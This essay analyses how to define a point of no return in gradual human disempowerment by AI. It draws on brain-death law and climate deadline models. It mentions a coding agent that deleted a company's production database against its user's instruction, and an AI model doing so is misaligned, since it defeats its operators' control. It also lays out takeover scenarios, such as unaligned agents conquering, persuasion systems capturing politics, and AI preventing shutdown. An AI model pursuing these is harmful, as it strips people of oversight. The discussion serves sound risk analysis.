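# Defining the Point of No Return in a Gradual Loss of Human Control over AI

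## Gradual loss of control and the legal definition of death

Gradual disempowerment is humanity's loss of influence over its economy, states and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a coordinated takeover. Researchers who worry about this process often say it could become irreversible. If so, there may be a point of no return, meaning the last moment when a particular actor, using particular means and making acceptable sacrifices, could still restore a given level of human control with a given probability. Control here means the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. There is no agreed account of where this point would lie, and a slow decline may not have one.

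Medicine and law have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. Once ventilators could keep a body breathing after its brain had stopped working, doctors and legislators had to decide which loss of function amounts to death, what makes that loss irreversible, and how to recognise it in a patient. They still disagree, but they have worked out distinctions that the newer debate about AI mostly lacks. The comparison is limited because physicians had seen many deaths before they argued about the definition, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation lose control to AI.

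### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with two reasons why large social systems serve people as well as they do. The first is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems need people to function, since economies need workers, armies need soldiers and ideologies need believers. The paper calls these explicit and implicit alignment, where "alignment" means the degree to which a system gives people what they want. It argues that much of this alignment is implicit, and that this is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

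The economy and the people in it depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and most of the money people spend comes from their own work. If AI does that work better or more cheaply, most income will no longer go to workers, and households will lose their bargaining power as employees and their influence as customers at the same time. Firms that insist on close human oversight risk losing to firms that do not. Expecting AI to replace workers also speeds up the replacement, because people and companies have less reason to invest in skills that a machine may soon supply, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes replacing them more attractive.

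States depend on their citizens for taxes, administration and military service. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenues and can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxpayers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. It could become even less responsive than any oil state, because automated police and armies would not refuse orders as human officers can and, with good enough surveillance, would remove the threat of revolt. Culture has had a comparable safeguard, because a belief system that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. This safeguard weakens if AI systems can produce, spread and consume ideas without people.

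Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can work against people as easily as for them. The state could respond to AI pushing down wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but companies can also use their wealth to influence the state, as the tobacco industry did for decades when it shaped both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also make people more vulnerable to another. Under large-scale redistribution, citizens come to depend on the state while the state stops depending on them, so they are more exposed if politics fails. The same competitive incentives also affect all three systems at once. This drift could happen without any AI wanting power, even while every individual AI system does what its operator asked.

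This argument rests on mechanisms and partial precedents. Rentier states support the claim that governments become less accountable when they need less from their citizens, but even those governments still need human officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that every historical society has relied on people in this way, which is why they expect AI to be different. It also means that history cannot test the full claim. The idea has nonetheless reached a general audience. In October 2026, CBS News covered it in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

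Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Growth is fast, public services run well and elections still take place. But most economic activity serves AI operations, and politicians increasingly rely on AI systems for advice and even for their understanding of the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous cultures in North America as a partial parallel, since some now have better means of expression than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive.

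These grades measure how much people have lost, not whether they can get it back. A poor population might still have several ways to change course when a comfortable one has none.

Kulveit and colleagues use strong but imprecise language about recovery. In the abstract, they warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. Elsewhere they call the disempowerment "permanent" and the loss of potential "irrecoverable", and they conclude that it could leave humanity in a position from which recovery is impossible, because the process may undermine the usual mechanisms for correcting mistakes. They also believe that intervention is still possible today, which puts any point of no return in the future, but they do not say what would mark it. Their research priorities include finding the "key thresholds or tipping points" past which human influence is "critically compromised", though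 they propose none. Such a threshold would not necessarily be a point of no return, because influence could be critically compromised and still recoverable.

The paper cites an older reason to look for the point of no return early. In his 2002 classification of existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow erosion of human potential or values. He noted that this erosion could already matter for policy, because near-term choices might make it inevitable. On that view, the point of no return could come long before anyone feels its effects.

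### What official definitions require

Policymakers more often speak of "loss of control", and their definitions differ on whether the loss has to last. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes more of the passage, which also lists possible sources of the risk, such as deception and self-replication, but does not require the loss to be irreversible. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

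The two definitions treat ordinary accidents differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user could not direct the system reliably, so the episode would be a loss of control under a literal reading of the EU wording. It would not be one under the 2025 report, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, since the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk" with a significant effect on the European market.

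The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changes the condition so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This is an improvement in at least one respect, because cost and possibility are facts about the situation itself, while whether a path is clear depends partly on what people know. A way back could exist without anyone having found it. The new wording still leaves open who would bear the cost, how much is extreme, and which methods a person must rule out before calling recovery impossible.

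Neither definition fits gradual disempowerment well. Both concern AI systems that escape human direction, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that could lose control even while each system remains obedient. A company might be able to switch off any one of its models, yet its country might be unable to feed itself without them. A footnote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which broad adoption and over-reliance undermine it, and limits the discussion to the active kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more general point that people can lose control without AI gaining it. It also observes that much of the literature never explains what control is, which makes it hard to say what has been lost.

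Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, places the gradual case inside the 2026 definition. He separates scenarios in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is impossible. He then divides the extremely costly ones into adversarial incidents, in which an AI works against its controllers, and accidental incidents, which arise from structural causes. He classes gradual disempowerment as accidental, and therefore as extremely costly rather than impossible to reverse. For such incidents he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions prepared in advance, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls. Kulveit and colleagues call the same process effectively irreversible, and the two views cannot both be right about its later stages. Gruetzemacher's own description includes people who have lost survival skills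 and cannot collectively decide to turn the systems off. It is hard to see who in that society would install a circuit-breaker or leave it switched on.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to organize these definitions by looking at the outcomes that researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They charted these by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

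The chart led them to propose three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The database accident belongs here, and they do not regard it as loss of control proper.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall in this range.
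- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios are here, and all four end in human extinction.

A threshold of about $1.4 billion in damage separates the first two degrees. This is the highest economic threshold that US security agencies used in 2011 to identify a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues found no established figure for it, and they warn that none of the boundaries is exact.

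The persistence axis measures how hard a harm is to interrupt, not whether it can be reversed, so it does not identify a point of no return. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. A society might stop its decline and still be unable to recover what it had lost. Because the scenarios contain so little information about duration, the severity and persistence scores both rely on the same estimate of economic damage. The chart therefore cannot show an event that is economically mild but permanent. Relative disempowerment could be such an event, since the economy might be growing throughout.

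The taxonomy leaves out human disempowerment, which a footnote puts beyond the scope of the work because of its "uncertain nature". That is reasonable for a method that needs a damage estimate for every scenario, but it means that the most detailed official-style scale of loss of control does not cover the gradual kind. Stix and colleagues do call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which the moment when control is lost may be difficult to identify, especially in advance.

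### How ventilators changed the definition of death

For most of history, doctors did not need to choose between the heart, the lungs and the brain when defining death, because when one failed the others followed within minutes. The brainstem drives breathing, the heart needs oxygen from the lungs, and the brain needs blood from the heart. The mechanical ventilator changed this by pushing air into the lungs of patients whose brains no longer triggered breathing. The heart generates its own rhythm, so with a supply of oxygen it kept beating. Typically such a patient had suffered a head injury, a stroke or a cardiac arrest, and the brain had swelled until pressure inside the skull exceeded blood pressure. Blood then stopped reaching the brain and its cells died, while the rest of the body stayed warm.

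In 1968 an ad hoc committee at Harvard Medical School published "A Definition of Irreversible Coma". The report described patients who did not respond to stimuli, did not move or breathe on their own, and had no reflexes, and it proposed treating their condition as a new criterion of death. The committee had two practical reasons. Keeping such patients on machines burdened families and hospitals, and the older criterion caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Critics have cited the second reason as an argument against the idea ever since. Bernat (2023) recounts in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* that some of them regard brain death as a legal fiction that permits organ donation.

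The next step in the United States was to make the law uniform, so that a person could not be dead in one state and alive in the next. The commissioners who draft model laws for the states worked out a text in 1980 with the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission on medical ethics. The commission published the reasoning behind it in 1981, in a report called *Defining Death*. Under the resulting Uniform Determination of Death Act, a person is dead who has sustained either of two losses:

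1. an irreversible stop in both circulation and breathing, or
2. an equally irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain", with the brainstem counted as part of it.

Doctors must determine death "in accordance with accepted medical standards". Most states adopted the Act with few or no changes. The Act does not define "irreversible", and a dispute later arose over whether the word means that a function cannot return or only that it will not.

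The presidential commission included two alternatives to reassure doctors that they could still check for heartbeat and breathing when a patient died without a ventilator, as most people do. Within months, the neurologist Bernat and two colleagues objected that, if the reasoning in *Defining Death* was sound, only one condition made a person dead, the irreversible loss of all brain functions, and there were two ways to test for it. Without a ventilator, a lasting stop in circulation and breathing is sufficient evidence, because the brain cannot survive it. With a ventilator, doctors have to examine the brain directly. Canada's Law Reform Commission proposed a statute based on this approach in 1981, and only Manitoba adopted it. The American commissioners began to revise their own Act in 2021 but suspended the work in 2023, citing the political climate and the range of views among those affected.

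### Definition, criterion and test

The objection depends on separating the definition of death from its criterion and its tests, which people easily confuse. A definition states what death is. On the account Bernat describes, death is the end of the organism as a whole, meaning the unified functioning that the parts of a body produce together and that no single part has alone. A criterion is the general condition that shows death has occurred, such as the loss of all brain functions. A test is a procedure for checking whether the criterion is met, such as shining a light into the pupils or disconnecting the ventilator under controlled conditions to see whether the patient tries to breathe.

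Doctors can use different criteria for death and still agree on most cases. The British criterion is the loss of brainstem function, but in practice British doctors reach nearly the same verdicts as American doctors because most of the bedside tests examine the brainstem anyway. Tests can also fail to match their criterion. According to Bernat, up to half of the patients who meet the American tests for brain death still have some hormone-regulating activity in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, so they don't meet the criterion that "all functions of the entire brain" have ceased. The American Academy of Neurology considers the leftover function inconsequential. The lawyers revising the Act were less comfortable with the discrepancy because courts had begun to question it.

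The same separation shows what is missing from the literature on gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues give a rough definition, an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. They also suggest many possible measurements that could serve as tests, including labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely consumed culture that people create, and the complexity of legislation. Their paper does not provide a criterion to connect the definition to the tests, a general condition that would show that people could no longer recover their influence. A fall in labour's share of GDP from 60% to 20% would be alarming, but without a criterion nobody can say whether the point of no return would have passed, be near, or still be a long way off.

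### What a threshold would be for

Doctors need a time of death for several purposes, including filling in a certificate, ending treatment and removing organs. A threshold for lost human control would also have more than one use, and a threshold that suits one use may be wrong for another.

One use of a threshold is to date a forecast. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that he saw an additional 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and the death of the last humans between 2040 and 2050. Ceding control is harder to date than extinction, and on his timetable it could come years earlier. If people are alive and prosperous in 2041, anyone scoring the forecast will have to say what counts as having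 ceded control. The threshold can serve this purpose even if it can be identified only in hindsight.

A policy trigger must be detectable while there is still time to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk thresholds of this kind, which are limits that set off specific risk-management actions when a system exceeds them. They may combine an AI system's capabilities with its reach and likely impact. A trigger should come well before the point of no return, because governments need time to respond and their estimates may be wrong. It may be useful even if there is no exact point of no return, just as a speed limit is useful even though there is no single speed at which driving becomes dangerous.

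The remaining use of a definition is to decide when to change aims. Once a doctor declares a patient dead, the hospital stops trying to save them and turns to the family or to organ donation. A society that could no longer regain control might likewise have reason to stop trying and instead seek, for example, secure living conditions under systems it does not govern. Gruetzemacher offers no response plan for scenarios in which regaining control is impossible, and concentrates on preventing them or turning them into ones in which it is possible but costly. Deciding to stop trying would require much stronger evidence than a policy trigger does. A government that acts too early on a trigger may sacrifice some economic growth, but people who wrongly conclude that recovery is impossible will give up control they could have regained.

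## A point of no return for whom, and by what means

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*, defined the point of no return as the date when people trying to prevent an AI takeover lose the ability to make much difference to it. He argued that this is the date that matters to them, and that the day AI systems hold power comes too late to be a useful threshold. He thought the point of no return could come years before AI had any political power or visibly sped up the economy.

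He was writing about career planning. Someone who expects a takeover in ten years might think there is time for a long degree first, but the degree is wasted if the chance to help disappears in year four. Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had likewise argued that, for existential risks in general, people should focus on the time when they can still do something, which may be well before the catastrophe.

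In one of Kokotajlo's three scenarios, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon have their own agents, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Once they release an unaligned agent, only another unaligned agent is strong enough to oppose it. Conquest by unaligned AI might then take years, but nobody can prevent it.

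Another scenario, the one closest to gradual disempowerment, needs no superhuman system. Many weaker AIs have spread through the economy, and they are improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks proposals to slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions. People who want a slowdown realise that they should have built a movement earlier, when fewer interests opposed it.

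In the remaining scenario, AI is good at little except persuasion. Powerful factions have the best persuasion tools because they have the most money and data, and public debate becomes so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risks seriously. Kokotajlo added that the people worried about AI might fall out with one another or get worse at finding the truth.

The "we" in his argument is the small group of people working to reduce AI risk. That choice affects when the point of no return comes. In the scenario of the profitable weak AIs, campaigners may have lost all their influence while a government with a large majority could still pass a law.

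Later that year, in *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo offered a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Growth figures would not have revealed this conquest, because world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo suggested that the rest of the world had passed a point of no return by 1700, though he added that changing the outcome may still have been possible then, only much harder than in 1000 or 1500. He also warned against relying on the analogy.

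The Philippines and Indonesia eventually regained self-government, while many of the peoples and languages of the Americas never recovered. So whether 1700 was too late depends on what the conquered societies were trying to get back and how long they could wait.

### The falling ball

In the most important objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's post, a reader argued that a point of no return makes sense only relative to a class of interventions. If a 1 kg ball is falling, for example, we can't say when it becomes too late to keep it from hitting the ground until we know what is available to stop it. If the only tool is a net of a certain strength, the point of no return is the moment when the ball is falling too fast for the net to stop it.

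The comment gives the net's limit as a force, but the ball's momentum (mass times speed) is what grows during the fall, so the point of no return depends on how much momentum the net can absorb. Gravity adds 9.8 units of momentum (kg·m/s) each second to a 1 kg ball. A net that can absorb 19.6 units works for the first two seconds, and one that can absorb 39.2 works for the first four. If the ball falls from 100 metres, it lands after about 4.5 seconds with about 44 units, so a net that can absorb more than that works until the ball lands.

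The reader concluded that the point of no return is part of a planner's model of the world, not of the world itself. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and replied that he had defined it relative to a "we" from the start.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the reader's. The boiling point of water depends on air pressure, but at a given pressure it is not a matter of opinion. Likewise, for a given net, the two-second figure is a fact about the ball and the net. The objection shows that Kokotajlo's definition was incomplete and that stating the means would complete it.

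As the reader pointed out, nobody can look up the point of no return first and then decide how strong a net to buy, because the point depends on the net. A government deciding how large an AI inspectorate to fund has the same problem. It would have to work out a date for each size of inspectorate and compare them.

The reader's further doubt is harder to answer. Influence in the real world is complicated, and people may lose it gradually without any identifiable point of no return. On this view, they lost some when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not give up his other work to focus on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that he measured loss from the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone.

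This stops the search from running back through history, but it creates a problem in the other direction. If people measure from their current influence every year, the point can stay ahead of them forever. Somebody with a tenth of today's influence in 2035 could truthfully say that most of it was still intact. Kokotajlo himself was still proposing ways to delay superintelligence in 2026, in a plan that he discussed with Lawfare, a publication on law and security, so he evidently thinks that some influence remains. To say how much has gone since 2020, he would need a fixed level to measure from. (Whether a smooth decline has a natural threshold in it is a separate question, which needs a mathematical model.)

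The list of means should include only actions that the people in question could find and carry out with the knowledge and time they have. Without this limit, there would never be a point of no return, because, as another commenter argued, people could in principle always sit down at a computer and type in the code of a safe superintelligence, even though nobody knows what that code is.

### Systems that nobody can switch off, and systems that nobody will

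Gabriel Alfour's *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* (2025) distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. Alfour, who has argued for a pause in AI development, defines the hard point as the moment when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point is the moment when people can still turn them off but will not want to, for instance because the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic lives depend on them. He believes the soft point is likely to come first and is about as difficult to recover from.

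OpenAI ran into a very mild version of this in 2025. It withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but brought the old model back for paying customers because people were attached to it. The company had no technical difficulty switching the model off. A society whose economy depended on such a model would have far stronger reasons to keep it.

Alfour also describes the soft point as a lack of "geopolitical will". A commenter questioned how this could be a point of no return, since political will comes and goes. Governments that are unwilling to restrict AI this year might be eager to do so in five years. A wave of layoffs, for example, might bring a party hostile to AI to power at the next election.

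Alfour replied that he had expressed himself badly. He meant a time when everything is "so captive" that no independent will to govern remains, not one when nobody wants to regulate AI. This is a better definition, but it makes the soft point harder to recognise, because a captured government and an unconvinced one may behave in the same way for years. They differ in what would happen if voters or ministers changed their minds. If the government is merely unconvinced, an election could still produce one willing and able to turn the systems off. Under capture, no such government could form or carry out its decision, because AI systems write the briefings, shape the news and draft the budget.

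Alfour's correction also makes the word "soft" a little misleading. A captured government has lost the ability to decide, which is closer to the hard point than to reluctance. In defining death, doctors have argued for decades over how far "cannot" differs from "will not."

### The five parameters

The date of a point of no return therefore depends on five parameters: who would have to regain control, what means they have, how much they may sacrifice, how much control they must regain by a set deadline, and how likely success must be.

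Suppose the first four are fixed. At any time *t*, the actor has a set of plans that use the available means and stay within the cost limit. Let *R*(*t*) be the probability that the best of these plans, if adopted at time *t*, restores the stated level of control. The point of no return is the last time at which *R*(*t*) is at least *q*, the required probability.

The word "last" answers the objection about political will. If *R*(*t*) drops below *q* under an indifferent government and rises again under the next one, the drop was not the point of no return. The drawback is that identifying the point requires a forecast that *R*(*t*) will stay below *q*, as well as knowledge of the present situation.

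Under this definition, an actor may also have no point of no return. *R*(*t*) may never fall below *q*, in which case recovery stays possible indefinitely, or it may never have reached *q* because the actor was always too weak. For example, a lone campaigner does not pass a point of no return when a government automates its army, because the campaigner could never have reversed the decision.

If the actor is given more means or a higher cost limit, the date of the point of no return can only stay the same or move later, because the actor keeps every plan it already had and may gain better ones. The same is true if we ask for less control or accept a lower probability of success.

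### A country that automates its tax and welfare offices

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. In 2030 a country hands its tax and welfare administration to AI systems, which assess what everyone owes, decide who receives benefits, and make the payments. The country has 20,000 officials who know how to do this work, half in tax and half in welfare. Each year 10% of those remaining retire or leave the field permanently, and nobody trains replacements.

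Suppose the national government wants the power to set the rules and overturn bad decisions within five years, with an 80% chance of success. It can pass laws and rehire former officials, but it will not let any benefit payment arrive more than a month late. To keep the service running while new recruits learn, it needs 8,000 experienced people. The number available falls below that during 2038, so the government's point of no return comes in 2038.

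The table changes one parameter at a time. All the staffing requirements are made up, and the dates follow from the 10% annual loss.

| Parameter changed | New condition | Experienced staff needed | Last year to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 8,000 | 2038 |
| Actor | The finance ministry acts alone and can recall only former tax officials | 8,000, from a pool that began at 10,000 | 2032 |
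| Means | A separately built AI system may help to check the work | 4,000 | 2045 |
| Cost limit | The government accepts six months of disrupted payments | 6,000 | 2041 |
| Level of control | Officials must review every decision themselves | 12,000 | 2034 |
| Level of control | Officials need only run a simple tax and pay everyone a flat sum | 2,000 | 2051 |
| Required probability | 95% | 10,000 | 2036 |
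| Required probability | 50% | 6,500 | 2040 |

The dates range from 2032 to 2051, although the country's decline is identical in every row. Two experts who put the point of no return in 2034 and 2051 might agree on every fact about the country but disagree about what it should be able to get back. They would probably argue about AI for some time before realizing that this was the source of their disagreement.

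In practice the parameters also affect one another. In 2030, when families still have savings and charities still run food banks, the government might accept six months of disruption. By 2040, if most households live from one automated payment to the next, it might accept none. That lower limit moves the date in the table from 2041 to 2038, which by then has already passed. This is one way to reach Alfour's soft point. At least as many officials are available as the forecast said, and the law still allows the government to rehire them, but the government will no longer accept the disruption.

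The second AI system gives the government seven more years only if officials can trust and direct it. If they cannot, they have replaced one system they do not control with another, and the 2045 date is wrong.

A government can also remove the point of no return for the original plan by training 1,000 new officials every year. The total would then level off at 10,000, where the 10% who leave each year equal the 1,000 who join, and never fall to the 8,000 that the plan requires. A government that wanted officials to review every decision would still lose its chance to do so, but in about 2045 instead of 2034.

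### The climate calculation

Climate scientists have already done this with real data. In *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) began with a "safe" region, such as all climate states in which warming stays below a limit. They then specified a set of possible emission cuts and the probability with which the climate must stay in the region. The point of no return is the first year in which even the steepest cut in the set would come too late to meet that requirement.

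They dated this point by when the concentration of greenhouse gases starts to fall. Governments and industries need years to begin cutting emissions, and the concentration keeps rising for a while after they do, so the deadline for deciding to act is earlier by the sum of both delays. Likewise, if the imagined country's parliament takes two years to pass the rehiring law, it has to start by 2036 to pass it in 2038, when 8,000 people are left.

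Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, estimated the latest dates at which the world could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below 1.5°C or 2°C. They fitted a simple model to the results of many large climate models and added random variation to represent how much those models disagree. They then ran the simple model many times to find the share of simulated futures that met each target.

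Without new policy, emissions in the model grow by 1% a year. Once policy starts, emissions in year *t* are

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀e^(0.01*t*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*) − removals,

where *E*₀ is the initial level, *m* is the share of energy from non-fossil sources and *a* is the share of fossil emissions that power plants and factories capture. The "moderate" policy raises both shares by two percentage points a year, and the "fast" policy by five. Since *m* was 14% in 2015, the moderate policy takes 43 years to end emissions and the fast one about 17. The "extreme" policy ends them overnight. Even the moderate policy was ambitious, because the non-fossil share had risen by less than half a percentage point in the whole decade to 2015.

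The table gives the last year to start for some of the combinations that Aengenheyster and colleagues tested. The percentages are the required probabilities of meeting the target.

| Policy | 2°C, 67% | 2°C, 95% | 1.5°C, 67% | 2°C, 67%, with large-scale carbon removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2035 | 2022 | 2018 | 2042 |
| Fast | 2045 | 2032 | 2027 | 2052 |
| Extreme | 2051 | 2038 | 2034 | 2058 |

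Moving from the moderate to the fast policy delays the deadline by about ten years. Relaxing the target from 1.5°C to 2°C delays it by about 17, and accepting a one-in-three risk of failure instead of one in ten delays it by seven to nine. For a 95% chance of staying below 1.5°C under the moderate policy, the deadline had passed before the simulations began in 2015. Most of these choices move the deadline more than the uncertainty about the physics does. Aengenheyster and colleagues found that changing one of the model's parameters by 10% usually moved the deadline by four years or less, although changing the parameter for the warming effect of greenhouse gases moved one deadline by eight.

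The deadline also depends on the baseline. Their model measures warming from the average temperature of 1861–1880. An eighteenth-century baseline adds 0.13°C to the warming so far and, under the moderate policy, brings the deadline for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C forward from 2022 to 2016. Kokotajlo's definition measures from the influence people have now, so its baseline moves every year.

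An earlier analysis by Stocker (2013) found that limiting warming to 2°C would become unachievable after 2017. Aengenheyster and colleagues put the deadline at 2035 under their moderate policy. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the definitions, since Stocker assumed that emissions would fall by 5% each year, left out carbon removal and attached no probability to the result.

Of the five parameters, the climate calculation specifies the means, the level to be restored and the probability. The cost limit appears only indirectly, in the judgement that a certain speed is feasible. The calculation does not specify an actor. No government controls the world's emissions, and nobody could end them overnight, just as nobody could type in the code of a safe superintelligence. So 2051 is not really anyone's deadline. Aengenheyster and colleagues sensibly use the extreme policy of ending emissions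 overnight as an outer limit, but a newspaper that reported 2051 as the point of no return would badly mislead its readers.

The 1.5°C target shows what can happen when a deadline passes. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) states that the pathways limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot are no longer attainable, and that the lowest peak in current scenarios is around 1.7°C. Scenarios that return to 1.5°C by 2100 rely on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The UN Environment Programme insisted that passing 1.5°C should not be seen as a point of no return, Common Dreams reported in 2026. *Overshoot* (2025), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, describes governments' current choice between holding warming somewhere above 1.5°C and trying to bring it back down over several decades.

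All of this is consistent, because it is no longer possible to avoid exceeding 1.5°C but it is still possible to get back to it. Van Zalinge and colleagues had anticipated the distinction by defining two points of no return, one that limits how many years the climate may spend outside the safe region and one that depends only on the climate's state in 2100. But choosing between them after the first deadline has passed is clearly dangerous. A society that was losing control to AI could redefine its goal in the same way, from governing its economy to auditing it, and then to being consulted about it, and at each stage it could report that the point of no return was still some way off. Writing down the required level of control in advance would make this harder.

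The calculation does not transfer to AI as easily as the definition does. Warming depends closely on a single measurable quantity, the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, and scientists have dozens of models to compare. Nobody has a comparable measure of human control. The climate model also assumes that the world's ability to cut emissions stays the same however warm it gets, so the fast policy is as feasible in 2045 as in 2025. In gradual disempowerment, the ability to intervene is part of what people lose, as if the net weakened while the ball fell. A net with a strength of 39.2 units could catch the ball during the first four seconds if its strength stayed constant, but only during the first two if it lost 9.8 units each second.

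## Which loss counts: institutions that still stand or the power to steer

In the imaginary country that automated its tax office, the number of experienced officials served as a measure of control. No such number exists for a whole society, so anyone specifying how much control people should regain must first say what control consists of. Suppose a country still holds an election every four years, its courts still sit, and its land registry still lists human owners. But AI systems draft every law and every judgment, and nobody has rejected a draft for ten years. People still have control if it consists of keeping these institutions, but they may have lost it if it consists of voters being able to change anything.

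Doctors and philosophers have a similar disagreement about death. They can agree on every measurement of a patient but not on whether the patient is alive, because they disagree about which loss ends a life.

### Three accounts of brain death

In *On the definition and criterion of death*, Bernat, Culver and Gert (1981) defended the whole-brain account, on which people die when they lose all brain function. They argued that the brain integrates the organs into a single organism by driving breathing, regulating blood pressure and temperature, and controlling hormones. When the brain stops for good, a ventilator can keep some of the organs working, but the organism no longer exists.

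Omelianchuk and DeGrazia (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, describe a further argument based on decapitation. Hardly anyone would say that a person had survived decapitation if machines kept the headless body's heart beating, but most people would say so if machines kept the severed head awake. Defenders of the whole-brain account regard brain death as an internal decapitation because blood no longer reaches the brain.

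The loss of "all functions" is a less demanding condition than it sounds, because a brain can meet it while some of its cells stay active, possibly for a long time. The US presidential commission distinguished functions from activities, as Bernat explains. A function is something a doctor can observe by examining the patient, such as breathing or a reflex. Activity is what cells do when nothing organises their work into a function.

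The narrower British account owes much to the neurologist Christopher Pallis. On this account, people die when they lose both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe unaided, which both depend on the brainstem. Pallis regarded the brain as the critical system of the body and the brainstem as the "critical system of the critical system". Critics worry about a rare injury that would destroy every brainstem function doctors can test but leave some awareness they cannot detect. Defenders reply that doctors must also establish that the patient has an injury affecting the upper brain.

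The higher-brain account of death drops breathing as a criterion and keeps only the capacity for consciousness. By this standard, a patient who can never be aware again is dead, even if they still breathe unaided, sleep and wake. The account appeals to philosophers who think that a human being is essentially a mind. In *An Alternative to Brain Death*, for example, McMahan rejects the common assumption that we are organisms and that our deaths are therefore the deaths of organisms. Many philosophers accept the higher-brain account, but no country has made it law. There is also no validated test for permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness, and neuroscientists have found hidden awareness in some patients who seemed to have none.

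Nobody thinks that a person in a dreamless sleep is dead. The higher-brain account can explain why, because it defines death as the loss of the capacity for consciousness. The sleeper isn't using that capacity but still has the parts of the brain that produce awareness.

### Bodies that keep working without a brain

The neurologist Alan Shewmon used actual cases to challenge the argument from integration. Bodies that met the whole-brain criterion went on absorbing nutrients, healing wounds, fighting infections and keeping their internal chemistry stable. A few grew, matured sexually or carried a pregnancy. Shewmon concluded that the brain enhances the body's unity but does not create it. The dispute has had legal consequences. Doctors declared Jahi McMath dead under California law in 2013 because her brain had stopped functioning. She got a second date of death in 2018, under New Jersey law,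 based on her circulation and breathing.

Some defenders of the whole-brain account deny that healing and the other functions are integrative in the relevant sense. Others argue that a living organism must integrate itself, so a body that relies on machines for its unity is no longer alive. Critics ask why the source of the unity should matter. They say that if a device could do everything the brain does for the body, losing the brain would not amount to death.

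This dispute shows why integration is a poor guide to control. A society in which AI systems run the supply chains, hospitals and courts might be better coordinated than any before it, even if its people no longer choose what that coordination is for. In gradual disempowerment, the problem is this loss of choice.

The US President's Council on Bioethics came closer to what we need in 2008, when it looked for something more concrete than integration. It proposed that every organism carries out a "fundamental vital work". The organism is receptive to its surroundings, it can act on them to get what it needs, and a felt need drives it to do so. Critics found this ad hoc as a definition of life, but it describes steering fairly well, since steering also takes information, some means of acting, and a purpose.

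### Destruction and lost information

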